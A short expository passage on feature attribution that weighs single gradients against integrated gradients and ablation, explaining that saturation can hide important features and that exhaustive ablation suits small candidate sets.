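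Whether the extra steps are worthwhile also depends on which mistakes matter. A single gradient may wrongly rank a feature near the top, but ablating that feature will expose the error with one forward pass. If saturation gives an important feature a score near zero, nobody will test it because it won't reach the shortlist. Integration is therefore most useful when missing a feature would be a serious problem, as in a search for misleading cues in a medical classifier. When there are only a few dozen candidates, it's better to ablate them all instead of approximating, and to test pairs or groups where redundancy is likely.
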